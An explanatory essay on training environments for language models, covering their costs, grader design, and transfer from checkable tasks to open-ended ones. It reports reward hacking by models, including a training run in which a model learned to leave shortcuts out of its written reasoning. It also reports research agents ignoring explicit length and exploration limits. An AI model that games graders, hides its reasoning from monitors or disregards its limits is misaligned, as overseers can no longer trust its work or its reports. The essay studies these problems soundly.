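To train a model on a new kind of work, such as filing expense reports, a developer needs problems, an environment in which the model can act, and a grader. Barber and Denain surveyed the industry that supplies these for the research institute Epoch AI, using information from 18 people at start-ups and AI laboratories. In one of their examples, the environment is a copy of Airbnb with realistic listings and prices. The model is prompted to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a given city on given dates, and the grader checks its answer. Mathematics problems often need no environment, because the model only has to write.

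Most prices the interviewees gave were between $200 and $2,000 for each prompt and its grader, with rare cases at $20,000. The environment costs extra. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, estimates that a copy of a website costs about $20,000 and reports that OpenAI bought hundreds of them for ChatGPT Agent. One interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as Slack. A single copy can support hundreds of tasks. For example, 300 tasks at $500 each would cost $150,000, much more than the $20,000 website they use. The total would be $170,000, or about $567 per task.

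Total spending on environments is large but well below the cost of computing. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year, and compare this with a projected $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026.

The computing used to train on a task can also cost more than the task itself. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates that 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens, cost $480, or $2,400 if the developer uses the task in five training runs. Mechanize sells environments, so it has an interest in persuading developers that expensive tasks are worth buying. But other evidence also suggests that attempts use a lot of resources. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the Olmo 3 models, reports that generating attempts took more time and energy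 during reinforcement learning than updating the model did. Preparing training data for these models, including selecting suitable problems, took a further 4.9 million hours of processor time. According to *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026), training with a verifier needs no worked solutions, but each pass through the problems costs substantially more than imitating worked solutions does.

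Language models now build many environments. *CrossEnv* (2026) describes a system that created 100 environments with 51,566 candidate tasks, using about 206 million tokens. That is about 4,000 tokens per candidate, or 6 cents at Mechanize's price of $15 per million. The 6 cents doesn't cover completing the tasks or rejecting bad ones, so it isn't directly comparable with the $200 to $2,000 for a finished task. In a sample of 100 tasks that passed selection, every reference solution ran successfully and received full marks.

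A grader that accepts correct solutions may also accept wrong ones. *CrossEnv* checked for this by leaving out a required step, and the incomplete solutions did not get full marks in the cases tested. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an environment in which a model has to diagnose faults in computer training jobs. In an early version, information attached to the prompts gave away the answers, so a simple program that looked for keywords got a perfect score of 1.000, and a model could have earned full reward without learning to diagnose anything. After the developer fixed this, the same program scored 0.296 and a mid-range language model scored 0.676.

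The people Barber and Denain interviewed named this problem, which they call reward hacking, as their main concern. A model asked to fix a bug might instead find the fix in a later version of the code. One founder said making a grader robust takes many rounds of revision. The tasks must also be neither too easy nor too hard. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2% to 3% of the time. At a 2% success rate, a group of 8 attempts has a 15% chance of including at least one success, and a group of 64 has a 73% chance.

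### Penalizing the written reasoning

Developers can penalize shortcuts, but they must be careful about which text the penalty depends on. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can use this reasoning to check whether a model has cheated. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduces Google's approach to the safety of one of its models. As part of that work, Google measured what happened in a training run that acted on the reasoning as well as the answers.

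Suppose an honest attempt at a coding problem passes the tests 40% of the time, while a shortcut always passes. Passing earns 1, and a penalty subtracts 1 if the model's reasoning mentions a shortcut. The expected reward is then 0.4 for an honest attempt, 0 for a shortcut that the model mentions, and 1 for a shortcut that it doesn't mention. The penalty makes the mentioned shortcut worse than an honest attempt, but the model earns the most by taking the shortcut and leaving it out of its reasoning.

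Measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), fit this account. During training, words that openly discussed shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have concluded that it was cheating much less. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

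Google also looked at a comparable run in which the training process no longer had access to the reasoning. The model still discussed shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop. The evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any released model, so the effect may be larger or smaller elsewhere.

### How far training on checkable tasks carries over

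If every kind of request needed its own problems and grader, training a language model would present the same difficulty as training the robot in three rooms, at greater expense. Language models would be much more useful if training on a few kinds of task also improved their performance on the rest. Earlier evidence was encouraging. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) reports that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was remarkably good at creative writing, although most of its reinforcement learning was on reasoning tasks.

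Such comparisons usually change both the prompts and the source of the reward, so it is hard to tell which caused a difference in results. Yin and colleagues varied the two separately. They used the same reinforcement learning algorithm to train copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model without instruction training, on 5,000 prompts each. The prompts were competition mathematics problems, questions from the web (mostly in science and engineering) or ordinary chat requests. The reward came from a verifier or from a reward model that never saw a reference answer. For comparison, they trained another copy to imitate 5,000 worked mathematics solutions.

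The table gives percentages on four tests. MATH500 contains mathematics problems and HumanEval contains programming problems. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard test open-ended conversation, and their percentages show how often a judge model preferred the tested model's response over one from a fixed baseline model.

| Training | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
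| Imitating mathematics solutions | 65.8 | 62.2 | 5.2 | 25.5 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics with a verifier improved programming scores by 24 points, although the prompts contained almost no programming. It also produced 45% of chat training's improvement on AlpacaEval and 71% on Arena-Hard. Imitating solutions to mathematics problems had almost no effect on conversation, so the improvement did not come from seeing more mathematics alone.

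Transfer from chat to mathematics was stronger than the reverse. Training on chat requests produced 93% of the improvement that training with the verifier did on MATH500, but only about 60% on the much harder problems of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may already capture something about correctness and sound reasoning. The training used 5,000 chat prompts, but it also depended on the large collection of human preferences from which the reward model had learned.

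Training on more problems with checkable answers did not close the remaining gap in conversation. General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers trained with a verifier on 46 times as many questions, scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval and 65.0 on Arena-Hard, about the same as the model trained on mathematics. A model trained on equal numbers of mathematics and chat prompts, with a single reward model, did better, scoring 54.0 on AlpacaEval and 76.6 on Arena-Hard, along with 78.6 on MATH500.

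These gains may be unusually large because the starting model had so much room to improve. *LegoEnv* (2026) trained Qwen3.8-27B, a larger and much newer model, on 1,516 environments assembled automatically from reusable parts. The model's pass rate in testing was 37.6% before training and between 38.3% and 41.3% at later checkpoints, a difference that was not statistically significant. The training reward kept rising after the pass rate levelled off, so the model kept improving on the training environments but not on others.

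Training can also make a model worse at skills its tasks leave out. Every request in *LegoEnv* is for a change, so the model earns no reward for declining. After two weaker models learned from examples in these environments, their scores fell by five to eight points on a test of whether a model refrains from using a tool when none is suitable. A developer who wants a model to decline some requests has to include such requests in its training.

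### The gap between verifiable and open-ended tasks

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They argue that AI has advanced quickly on tasks where success is easy to check, but that tests of such tasks reveal little about long, messy work. Their main example is research on AI itself.

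As evidence, they cite *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026). The team gave the research question from each of two unpublished conference papers to an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 in model credits, additional computing for experiments and access to the web. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

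According to Kirgis and colleagues, the agents dismissed promising hypotheses after testing them on small or artificial datasets. When automated reviewers criticized the papers, the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach. Each agent spent less than half its budget. A repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems.

This evidence is detailed but covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were reading and had their own answers to the same questions. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also helped run the study, so it does not independently support their view. Testing two papers at one time can show a gap, but not whether it is growing. Kirgis and colleagues plan further tests with newer models, which could show this.

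The study also does not isolate the effect of open-endedness. The agents ignored explicit limits on paper length and instructions about how long to spend exploring. A program could check whether they followed both, so a developer could reward compliance with an ordinary verifier. These failures may have more to do with working for six days than with the lack of a correct answer. Choosing a hypothesis worth testing is harder to verify, because even experts may need months to find out whether the choice was good.

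The experiments by Yin and colleagues are evidence against a wide gap for shorter tasks. Conversation has no answer key, but training with a mathematics verifier improved it considerably, and training with a reward model improved it much more. The judge model that scored the conversations may share some of the reward model's preferences, but the advantage of chat training remained when the scoring discounted length and formatting. A task with no verifier can therefore still have a usable reward if people can compare two attempts reliably. Comparing two short replies to a letter is easy. To compare two research projects, however, Kirgis and colleagues needed experts on the exact question, who spent days on their reviews, and a reward model would have to learn from many such comparisons.
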